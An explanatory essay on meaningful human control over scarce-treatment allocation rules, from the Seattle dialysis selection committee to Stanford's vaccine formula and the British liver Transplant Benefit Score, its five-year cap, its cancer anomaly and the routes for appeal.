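# Meaningful human control in organ allocation and pandemic triage

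## What human control over an allocation rule could mean

In organ allocation, a health system decides which patient gets a donated kidney, liver, heart or lung. Pandemic triage is the same kind of decision about ventilators and intensive-care beds when an outbreak fills hospitals faster than they can add equipment. In both, some patients whom the treatment would probably have saved die because it went to someone else. Health authorities now mostly make these choices with an allocation rule, a written or coded procedure that ranks patients for a scarce treatment. Some rules are a few lines of arithmetic, while others, such as the score that ranks British patients for a liver, use statistical models of survival. Researchers have also proposed using AI models, and legislators have begun to require human oversight by law.

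Meaningful human control means that people, and not only a system, direct a grave decision and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people fear that a machine will kill without a person deciding. It fits medicine awkwardly, because one purpose of an allocation rule is to restrain the people who would otherwise choose. The best-known example of people choosing without such a rule comes from Seattle in the 1960s.

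### A committee without a formula

Until 1960 permanent kidney failure was fatal. Dialysis machines could already clean the blood outside the body, but every session destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors used them only for patients whose kidneys would soon recover. In March 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner and his colleagues gave a dying machinist a permanent Teflon tube that joined an artery to a vein, and he lived on dialysis for another eleven years. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962. It had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*, a history of dialysis and health law.

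The county medical society appointed seven unpaid citizens to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. A panel of physicians first removed the candidates it thought medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Shana Alexander (1962) quoted one of the doctors who briefed the committee: "We really dumped it on them." The committee excluded children and everyone over 45 on the doctors' advice, then restricted treatment to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. It listed factors to weigh in choosing among the remaining candidates, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation, but had no formula for combining them.

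Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places to fill and five candidates. It ruled out a housewife from Walla Walla early because her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. One member favoured a chemist and an accountant for their education. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength, and the labour leader reasoned that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

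Several members distrusted what they were doing. The state official told Alexander that they were making life-or-death decisions on "a virtually intuitive basis". Their only information came from each patient's own doctor, who knew that a frank answer might lose the patient a place, and some doctors wrote better letters than others. At the first meeting, the members had seriously discussed drawing lots.

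They also worked in secret. They withheld their own names, knew the patients only by number, and would not disclose how many cases they had heard, so the rejection rate is uncertain. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimated in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee turned down 20 of 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967. But Alexander, writing in the first year, put an eligible candidate's chance of selection at only about one in four. Patients had no regular way to contest a refusal. The minister, John Darrah, recalled one exception in the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. In 1963, after the committee had rejected a man as too old, he and his lawyer walked into a meeting, and the shaken members bent the age limit of 45 and accepted him.

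David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier made the most influential attack on the committee in 1967, in the UCLA law review. They accused it of measuring people by middle-class suburban values and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". According to Sanford, they argued that broad discretion was perhaps defensible while dialysis was experimental, but that once the treatment worked, justice required a fair and open procedure. Every alternative criterion they examined seemed to them better than comparing patients' social worth case by case. Three decades later, Darrah partly conceded the point about values. He said the members had not been conscious of any bias, but that a committee of that composition would naturally lean that way.

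The practice ended when more money became available. Sanford dates the last selections to 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations together covered every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred to the centre. On 30 October 1972, President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to chronic kidney failure. The law covered more than 90 per cent of the population, according to Rettig's *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* (1991), and it removed the need for such committees across the country. The problem of choosing between patients remained for organs, because Congress could not buy more livers the way it could buy more dialysis machines.

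People made every decision in Seattle, but a rejected patient still had no published reasons, no named decision-maker and no right of appeal. Selection by doctors was hardly more transparent. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, nobody knows exactly how the Royal Free Hospital in London picked its first 13 long-term dialysis patients, although the dialysis pioneer Stanley Shaldon later thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income.

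A committee can improve on this and still use judgement. When South Africa's Western Cape had to ration the same treatment, doctors, patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople drafted written priorities, which the provincial government formally adopted, and patients could appeal. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes three priority categories based on the likelihood of a good outcome. Social factors still counted, and anyone could find out how they were used.

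### From waiting list to offer

In organ transplantation, a committee usually sets the priorities in advance and a computer applies them. The details vary by country and organ, but the process is broadly the same. First, the hospital's transplant team decides whether to put a patient on the waiting list, a step called listing. The computer never ranks patients the team turns down. Staff enter each listed patient's blood group, body size, diagnosis and test results, and update them as the patient's condition changes.

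When a donor becomes available, staff at an allocation agency enter the donor's details. Software removes the patients who could not use the organ, for instance because of their blood group, then scores and ranks the rest. The resulting list, called the match run, applies only to that organ, and the next donor will produce a different order. The agency then offers the organ to the first patient's hospital. Clinicians there accept or decline, usually in a hurry because organs deteriorate outside the body. If they decline, perhaps because the organ is damaged or the patient has an infection, the offer passes to the next patient.

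People act at both ends of the allocation process, but the comparison between patients happens in the middle. A surgeon who accepts a liver judges whether it suits a particular patient, and nobody at that point asks whether the first person on the list should have come before the fortieth.

An invented rule shows where that judgement went. Suppose blood tests give each patient an urgency figure *U* between 0 and 100, and the patient gains one point for every month *m* on the list:

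*S = U + m*

Suppose an allocation rule adds a patient's urgency score to the number of months they have waited. Patient A has an urgency of 60 and has waited 5 months, for a total of 65. Patient B has an urgency of 50 and has waited 20 months, for a total of 70, so B is offered the organ. Someone had to decide that 15 extra months of waiting outweigh 10 points of urgency, and that decision now applies to every patient on the list.

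Unlike organ allocation, ventilator triage involves no waiting list and no donor. A hospital scores the patients it already has, and a triage officer or team assigns the ventilators. Some protocols also require staff to rescore patients after a few days and allow them to move a ventilator from one patient to another.

### A phrase from the debate on weapons

In 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but its own military doctrine suggested that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its sensors alone. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British campaign group, argued that the assurance meant little without a definition of human control, because a human always sets *some* of a weapon's parameters. The group called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, which would require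 at least that the operator has adequate information about the target and the likely effects, that a person takes a positive action to start the attack, and that the people responsible are accountable for the outcome. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva for talks on these weapons gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

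The requirements about information and accountability carry over to medicine easily enough, but the insistence on control over each individual act does not. Seattle had that kind of control, and a transplant service that let staff reconsider every ranking by hand would allow favouritism again. If people are to control an allocation rule, much of that control has to come from how they write and supervise it.

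### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an account that allows for this. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that run through machines and organisations, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

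The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the result would have changed to match if the facts or reasons had been different. A system can have a good record and still fail this test. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies correctly, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have misclassified a husky in snow.

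The invented liver rule passes part of this test. If patient A's blood tests worsened and *U* rose to 75, A's score would become 80 and A would move ahead of B, as the people who wrote the rule would want. Suppose instead that A's blood tests stay the same, but A has a tumour that will soon make a transplant impossible. The formula has no term for tumours, so the order does not change. If the rule's writers meant to help patients before it was too late, the rule fails to track their reasons in this case.

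A badly chosen measure can understate how sick a whole group of patients is. Government Technology describes a 2019 study in *Science* of hospital algorithms that used past health spending as a stand-in for sickness. Less money had been spent on Black patients' care, so the algorithms rated them healthier than equally ill white patients.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons a rule tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policymakers as well as those of the operator, so a rule can remain under human control even if a surgeon disagrees with every ranking it produces. A rule can also track human reasons and still be bad. If a committee wanted unmarried patients to rank lower, a formula that deducted points for being unmarried would track the committee's reasons.

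Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one of the people who design, build or run the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but was capable when deciding to drink.

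The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and a simple ranking rule can fail this condition. Suppose patient A dies. The statistician who built *U* knew that blood tests miss tumours, but assumed that surgeons would correct for it. The surgeons knew that they would have to face the family, but assumed that *U* covered everything important. Each had only one of the two kinds of understanding. One remedy would be to have a named official sign the rule on a page that also lists its known weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

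The Seattle case shows a weakness in the tracing condition. The minister told Alexander that if he ever met a man he had voted against, he would explain his reasons. He understood what his vote did and that others might reproach him for it, and the condition requires only this understanding. But he was anonymous, so a rejected patient could not have found him. Accountability also requires someone who is entitled to ask for reasons and a place to ask for them.

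### Gaps, crumple zones and a vaccine formula

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a system stood between people and the outcome. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the idea in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict what it will do, so it is unfair to blame them, and that blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in 2007, concluding that none of the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine could properly be blamed. Much of the later work on human control aims to prevent such gaps, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes preventing them as the purpose of the concept.

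Others think responsibility gaps are rare or avoidable. Mark Roorda argues that military targeting procedures already close them, because commanders who follow the procedures use a weapon only where it will do what they intend, and commanders who ignore the procedures are to blame. Sven Nyholm similarly treats the people around an automated system as its supervisors, which leaves responsibility with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply to Roorda that a procedure can assign a duty to someone who lacks the knowledge to carry it out.

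The sceptics are mostly right about a fixed points formula, because it does not learn and a person chose every term in it. Matthias's version of the problem hardly arises, although it could return with AI models whose makers cannot say why one patient outranks another. With a fixed formula, knowledge can still be divided between the statistician and the surgeons, but better organisation can prevent that.

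People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In triage, the obvious person to be blamed this way is the doctor who tells a family that their father did not qualify because of his score.

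In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital system, used an algorithm to rank its staff for 5,000 initial doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven doses went to residents, the doctors in training who were treating Covid patients face to face, while senior doctors at lower risk ranked ahead of them, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). RTInsights' *Stanford's Vaccine Mishap Blamed on Complex Algorithm* puts the total number of residents at 1,300. The allocation algorithm was blamed first. When about a hundred residents and fellows protested, a Stanford director, Tim Morrison, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," BigDATAwire (2020) reported.

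Stanford's vaccine "algorithm" was a rules-based formula that combined age, job variables and public health guidance, according to STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020). Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that it was not very complex and that researchers had argued over whether it should be called an algorithm at all. People had picked the factors and the weights, so there was no responsibility gap, but the word "algorithm" made their role harder to see. Stanford accepted "complete responsibility" for errors in carrying out the plan, in a statement that appears in Slashdot's *Stanford Algorithm Decided To Vaccinate Only Seven of Its Frontline COVID-19 Workers*, and abandoned the formula. The statement named no individual.

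In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, resident Angela Primbas complained that residents, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision. Their exclusion may matter more than anything in the arithmetic, because any of them would have had a reason to count the residents on the finished list, which would have taken a few minutes.

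### Six points of control

Whether people control an allocation rule depends on what they can do at six points in the process. Different people are usually in charge at different points.

1. Setting the rule. People decide what the rule is for, which facts count and how heavily. They may want to save the most lives, to save the most years of life or to treat the sickest first, and these aims can produce different rankings of the same patients. A choice made here reaches every later patient.
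2. Entering data. Clinicians supply the diagnoses and test results. Listing belongs here too, because it determines whether there is a patient to rank at all. A well-designed formula will still misplace people if the figures are wrong, and staff who know the formula also know which figures would help their own patients.
3. Acting on the ranking. Agency staff make offers in the order of the match run or depart from it, and the transplant centre accepts or declines. In a pandemic the triage officer gives or withholds the ventilator.
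4. Granting exceptions. An exception is an approved departure from the score or criteria for one patient, such as extra points for the patient with the tumour. Exceptions repair failures of tracking. They also bring back discretion, and with it the advantage of a persuasive doctor or a lawyer at the door.
5. Hearing appeals. Patients, families or clinicians ask a body with the power to change a decision, or the rule itself, to look again. Speed is critical, since an appeal that succeeds after the patient has died can only help someone else.
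6. Monitoring or stopping the system. People compare the results with what the authors of the rule intended, and have the authority to amend or suspend it. At Stanford the residents did the monitoring themselves, by protesting, after the first list had already gone out.

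## The score that ranks British patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation in the United Kingdom, counted 781 patients on the liver waiting list in its annual report for 2024/25. Since March 2018, it has ranked most adults on that list by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). The score is an estimate of how long a patient would survive over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus how long they would survive without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

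A liver used to go to the transplant centre nearest the donor, where doctors picked a patient. They were guided by UKELD, a severity score that uses a few blood markers and resembles the MELD score of the United States and Germany. NHS Blood and Transplant now describes the old practice as neither equitable nor transparent. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gave two aims for the replacement: more years of life from the livers transplanted, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit serves the second aim much better than the first, which causes most of the controversy about the score.

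### Two predictions and a subtraction

NHSBT's statisticians built the score from two models of survival, which they label M1 and M2 in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a methods paper from 2021. M1 estimates a patient's survival over five years on the waiting list. M2 estimates the same patient's survival over five years after a transplant with the particular liver on offer. The score is the difference:

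*TBS = M2 − M1*

The statisticians fitted the original M1 to the records of 4,827 adults who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the original M2 to 3,484 transplants from the same years. Both are Cox models. A Cox model starts with a baseline curve, which gives the share of typical patients still alive at each point in time, and then raises or lowers the risk of death according to each patient's characteristics. If 80 in 100 typical patients survive a year, and one patient's blood tests double the risk of death, that patient's estimated chance of surviving the year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 in 100. Adding up the chance of being alive on each day of the five years gives the patient's expected length of survival, which can't exceed five years.

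The 2018 version of the score used 28 facts about the patient and the donor. A working group later agreed to keep only the statistically significant ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect that October, lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, kidney support, several blood results and, for liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death.

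M1 is the harder model to get right because nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant. Doctors generally gave livers to those in greatest need, so the sickest patients left the waiting-list records shortly before they might have died. Treating those departures as random would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list.

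Data for the later years were also sparse, because few patients are still waiting after two years. For the updated version, the working group therefore agreed on a simulated baseline curve, which it based on other registries and known data. The original software treated anyone who joined the list after 2012 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer, and the group found that choosing a different year changed the curve a great deal. The score, which the computer calculates to five decimal places, depends on these choices.

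The score applies only after several other groups have been considered. When a brain-dead donor's liver becomes available, super-urgent patients come first, in order of registration. Next are patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, and patients who also need another organ. Children and very small adults have priority for part of any liver that surgeons can split.

For the remaining adults, the computer chooses at random between two lists. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking the list ranked by the TBS and a 10 per cent chance of picking a list of patients with "variant syndromes", who are ranked by waiting time. These are conditions, such as unbearable itching, whose severity the usual blood tests do not capture. NHSBT based the odds on this group's share of new registrations. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 4,910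 livers reached this stage between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first wave of Covid, and 491 of them went to the variant list. The Seattle committee had discussed drawing lots between individual patients, but the British scheme uses the draw to choose a list.

### A 62-year-old and a 31-year-old

The five-year cap can make the subtraction favour older patients, even though younger ones have more years to gain. Both patients and all the figures in the table are invented for illustration.

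| Expected years of life | 62-year-old | 31-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Next five years, without it | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| **Gain under the cap** | **2.5** | **1.8** |
| Whole lifetime, with the liver | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Whole lifetime, without it | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **12.9** | **31.1** |

Under the cap, the 62-year-old gets the offer. The two transplants look almost equally good over five years, so the order depends on who would die sooner without one. Over a lifetime, the 31-year-old would gain more than twice as much as the 62-year-old.

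Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report that real scores behave in a similar way in their essay *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* About 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so M2 is roughly 4.5 years for most groups of patients, and the ranking depends almost entirely on M1. NHSBT had adopted the score to weigh the benefit of a transplant as well as the need for one, but the result was close to a measure of need alone.

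There is a reasonable case for ranking by need. The 31-year-old in the table can expect almost four years in which another liver might become available, and the 62-year-old only about two. A lifetime score would put the younger patient first for nearly every liver, and older patients could die while livers went to younger ones who were able to wait. Statisticians would also have to use records that begin in 2006 to forecast survival thirty years after an operation.

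But this argument cannot justify a pattern that Attia and colleagues (2024) found in a modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. The predicted benefit of a transplant rose so much with age that older patients whose disease was too mild for the minimum listing criteria outscored many younger patients with severe and urgent disease. A patient too well to join the list does not need a liver more urgently than one who may soon die. Seven patient groups quote the finding in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The study modelled scores, so it shows how the TBS ranks patients, but not how many younger people died as a result. In 2023, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, made the stronger claim to the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

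A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In official feedback that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group objected that a five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. It added that children had priority for small livers, whereas young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the developers never realised how much the cap would affect younger patients. In a 2024 paper, the developers discussed the cap as a limitation but did not mention this effect.

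The cap makes the score fail the tracking condition. If a new drug let young recipients live fifty years after a transplant instead of thirty-five, no patient's score would change, even though more years of life was one of NHSBT's two announced aims.

The published list of inputs would not have revealed the problem, because it showed that age counted but not in which direction. Narayanan and colleagues argue that a score's target variable, the quantity it estimates, often matters more for fairness than its inputs. For example, removing age from both models would give two patients with the same test results the same score. That would help the younger one, but the score would still not count the decades of life beyond the fifth year.

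Some patients had a different complaint, according to Trivedi. They found the ranking particularly unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people more often had it from drinking and other habits. Narayanan and colleagues point out that such judgements are hard to put into a formula, since no committee would want to decide how many points a drinker should lose. That reluctance seems sensible after the Seattle committee gave a businessman credit for his church work. The objection about lost years of life is stronger because it does not require anyone to judge how a patient has lived.

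### How cancer lengthened a patient's expected life

Attia and colleagues had already reported in *The Lancet* in March 2023 that, oddly, M1 predicted *longer* survival without a transplant if a patient's diagnosis changed from ordinary liver disease to liver cancer and everything else stayed the same. A longer prediction lowers the patient's score. In the first three years of the scheme, apart from the Covid suspension, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS.

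The statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues guessed that the cancer patients in the data might have been younger or healthier in other ways. According to NHSBT's methods paper, the cancer patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers worked much better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre against 57, and only 4 per cent were in hospital against 17 per cent. The cancer model was also fitted to only 660 patients, compared with 3,859 for the other. The method did not require the two models to treat the same blood results consistently. Each could look sensible by itself, so the fault became visible only when someone ran the same patient through both.

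Prasad and colleagues (2023) answered the critics in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad's group argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and fare badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may well justify a low rank for some of these patients, but it does not explain why a tumour should add to anyone's expected survival when the blood tests are identical.

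NHSBT had noticed early that cancer patients were getting few offers. The committee that monitors the scheme raised concerns about this, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, the specialists who write the liver rules, agreed to set up a working group. The working group ran fourteen simulations to test alternative estimates on a year of real waiting-list patients. New estimates went into use on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the working group was created and five months before the *Lancet* letter. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking NHSBT whether the change had worked.

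### Fewer deaths on the list

The main defence of the score is that fewer people die waiting. Allen and colleagues (2024), in the *Journal of Hepatology*, found lower mortality on the waiting list under the new scheme. Prasad and colleagues made the same point in their reply, and the seven patient groups accept it in an otherwise critical statement.

NHSBT's own monitoring figures are more mixed. Among adults who joined the list in the three years to March 2017, between 10 and 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Under the new scheme, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent depending on the year. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly, so there is no sign that a score so close to a measure of need gives livers to patients too sick to survive the operation.

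It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the score, because NHSBT began sharing livers nationally on the same day it introduced the TBS. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from reaching very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. A fairer test would compare the TBS with the old severity score applied to a single national list. The supply of organs has also changed, which may explain some of the worse years. In a letter to a coroner, NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that the pool of potential donors was 18 per cent smaller than before the pandemic and that the rate of family consent had fallen from 68 to 59 per cent.

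The *Lancet* critics preferred a different score, MELD, and did not ask for a return to choosing patients by hand. Other doctors promptly replied that MELD has its own problems with cancer patients.

### What a surgeon decides

In June 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) published *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a description of its allocation software, on the government's website. According to the description, clinicians in the transplant centres make the final decision on whether to accept an organ for the intended patient. This is accurate, but that decision gives clinicians less control than it seems to.

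NHSBT staff offer the liver to the highest-ranked patient's transplant centre, which has 45 minutes to answer. The centre can accept it only for that patient, so a surgeon cannot give it to someone else on the ward, even if they think that person needs it more. The surgeon can refuse the liver for the named patient, but it then goes to the next patient in the ranking, who may well be in another city.

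Suppose a surgeon in Birmingham accepts a liver for the 62-year-old in the table, having judged that it suits this patient. The 31-year-old may be in a hospital in Leeds, under doctors who never learn that the liver existed. No clinician has compared the two, so the surgeon's acceptance is a decision about the 62-year-old only. The people who chose and approved the score decided about the other patients years earlier, without knowing who they would be.

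Surgeons do use their power to decline livers. In the scheme's first ninety months, patients who received named offers had a median of two each, but 69 patients had eleven or more, and one had 34. After surgeons decline a liver for seven named patients in a row for reasons to do with the donor or the organ, NHSBT offers it to every centre at once, and a centre may take it for any suitable patient. Surgeons transplanted 777 livers through this fast track, compared with 2,598 through named offers to adults on the two lists. Clinicians therefore have a large say in which livers are used, but very little in how patients are ranked.

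Livers donated after circulatory death, when the donor's heart has stopped, are the main exception. They carry about twice the risk of graft failure, and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) left them out of the 2018 scheme. Each liver goes first to the centre in whose zone the donor died, and doctors there choose the recipient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first ninety months (1,699 of 6,623). NHSBT notes in its policy that most centres choose the patient in greatest need, and it lists other factors they should weigh.

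PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, values this discretion. The disease scars the bile ducts and usually appears in early adulthood, so its patients are among those the cap hurts. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls the circulatory-death livers "a lifeline" for some of them, because doctors can use these organs to make up for a low score. Local discretion, which the national scheme was meant to replace, therefore offsets some of the harm the scheme causes. It also makes a young patient's chances depend partly on whether the local doctors notice the problem.

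In one situation, surgeons weigh two identified patients against each other. If a patient becomes super-urgent after another centre has accepted a suitable liver but not yet implanted it, the patient's surgeon may call that centre and ask for the liver. Once the intended recipient has heard about the offer, the liver should move only if both surgeons agree. This is the closest the British scheme comes to the kind of choice the Seattle committee made, and the two doctors making it each represent their own patient.

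### Challenging a rank

Sarah Meredith was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, when she found out by accident that the TBS existed and would decide her place in the queue. The Financial Times told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues recount it. Her liver doctors didn't know even the basics of the score. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She learned that no doctor could override the score and that she had no way to appeal.

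NHSBT had tried to inform patients at the start. In 2018, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* told people on the list to expect a letter about the new system. A web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team later helped Meredith see how the score treated someone like her, without having to follow the statistics. Harrison also published the findings on age and cancer with Attia and other researchers.

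Her doctors' ignorance of how the score worked is a problem for the tracing condition, because the statisticians who understood it did not have to face her as her doctors did.

NHS Blood and Transplant has a separate route onto the waiting list for exceptional patients who fall outside the normal criteria, and a National Appeals Panel rules on their cases. In a review of the panel's cases, all ten appeals for children had succeeded, and the appeals it declined were mainly for older patients with cancer. The panel has no power over where a patient ranks once on the list, so someone could win an appeal and never come near the top.

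According to NHSBT's more generous account in its 2025 description of the software, patients with questions about where they appear in a match run can "challenge the information used and seek human intervention" through their doctors, a patient group or NHSBT. NHSBT passes their views to the appropriate body, such as the advisory group for that organ, and promises to explain why it accepted or declined each challenge.

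This can be reconciled with Meredith's experience. A challenge could correct an old blood result that a patient's hospital had submitted, which is useful because the ranking depends on centres regularly sending in fresh figures, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains. But Meredith objected to the rule itself. The Liver Advisory Group, which could change the rule, meets every six months, and a change would apply to everyone. NHSBT describes no procedure for moving up a single patient whose data are correct.

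There is some reason for caution about creating an appeal over rank. When the panel admits a patient to the list, it slightly disadvantages everybody already there. A successful appeal over rank would move one patient above particular others, who would not know about the hearing and would have nobody to argue for them. Patients with determined doctors would probably do best, as they did in Seattle. A panel could limit this by deciding on written grounds that apply to every similar patient, although it would then be making rules as well as hearing appeals.

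Accountability is clearer after a death. NHSBT names its Director of Organ and Tissue Donation and Transplantation as the senior person responsible for the allocation software, and a coroner can demand a reply from the organisation. Maisie Almond, a child on the super-urgent list, died in Leeds in October 2024 while waiting for a liver. The TBS played no part, since super-urgent patients do not receive a score. The assistant coroner, A. Farrow, raised the shortage of livers and noted that guidance against using livers donated after circulatory death in such cases had narrowed the pool.

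The director and the medical director replied in April 2026 that surgeons usually have to split an adult liver for a child, that splitting livers donated after circulatory death has led to serious complications around the world, and that NHSBT would evaluate a newer technique as it spread to all retrieval teams. In this case, an official with the right to ask questioned a specific rule, and identifiable people gave their reasons for it. But the exchange began only after a death, and the answer came eighteen months later.

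### Suspending and repairing the scheme

On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes. At the same time, what it called an "unexpected and untested" change went into the liver scheme and affected how many patients appeared by name in the match run. Staff removed the change on 19 September. For those eight days, the rule that ranked patients differed slightly from the one the advisory group had approved. Transplant surgeons accepted and declined livers as usual throughout, and they could hardly have noticed from a single offer that a name was missing from the list.

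People suspended the ranking quickly during the pandemic. On 27 March 2020, NHSBT's medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed that a centre could use a liver for any of its patients, even if the offer named someone else. Named offers resumed on 9 July. Between those dates, surgeons carried out 140 liver transplants on non-emergency adults, and livers from both types of donor went to those in urgent clinical need.

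NHSBT can also make smaller repairs to the score. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee and a core group of the Liver Advisory Group, it set the factor for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The October 2025 policy still lists "inpatient status" among the 16 patient characteristics without noting this change, although it does note that donor type currently has no effect. A patient without cancer who read the list would reasonably conclude that being in hospital affected their score.

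Changes to the score's design have taken far longer. NHSBT promises a full review of each scheme after five years, which for livers would have been March 2023. It presented draft recommendations in September 2025, ten years after the patient group's warning about age. According to PSC Support, the reviewers found that some adjustments had still not been made more than five years after the advisory group and its working groups agreed them. The charity blames a lack of resources and asks for adequate computer systems. If the charity is right, the doctors and statisticians who govern the score have sometimes lacked the means to make changes they had the authority to make.

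### The 2025 review

The reviewers consulted patients, the public and clinicians, but only well after the score's design was fixed. Americans, by contrast, argued in public over their kidney allocation rule for a decade before adopting it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, said any recommendations from the review would go to NHSBT's medical director and senior management.

PSC Support described the draft in its response of 29 September 2025. The reviewers recommended a need-based score that included quality of life and clinical factors beyond the old UKELD score, and that no longer used age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard exception points, a fixed addition to their score, and the separate cancer and variant arrangements would merge into one system. The reviewers also recommended a tool for people to calculate their own scores and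 an appeals process for priority decisions.

That last proposal is hard to reconcile with NHSBT's statement three months earlier that patients could already seek human intervention over their rank. PSC Support wants the appeals process introduced immediately, and thinks this requires showing patients their scores, since they can hardly contest a number they haven't seen.

A score based on need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because M1 already determines most of the ranking. The important change would be to the definition of need, which at present is the risk of dying within five years. One patient who wrote in support of the joint statement, and who was 27 at the time of the transplant, had secretly planned a way to end their life if it got any worse. Another had stopped work and could do little except sleep on the sofa. Neither fact would have raised the patient's TBS. The reviewers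 acknowledged that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, and doctors' reports of suffering would be much easier to inflate than blood test results.

Exception points raise a similar problem. PSC Support asks NHSBT to identify disadvantaged groups before the redesign and award them "appropriate exception points", naming its own patients as one such group. Their case is good, but patients with a rarer disease and no charity to represent them may have an equally good one, and awarding points for one diagnosis moves patients with other diagnoses down the ranking.

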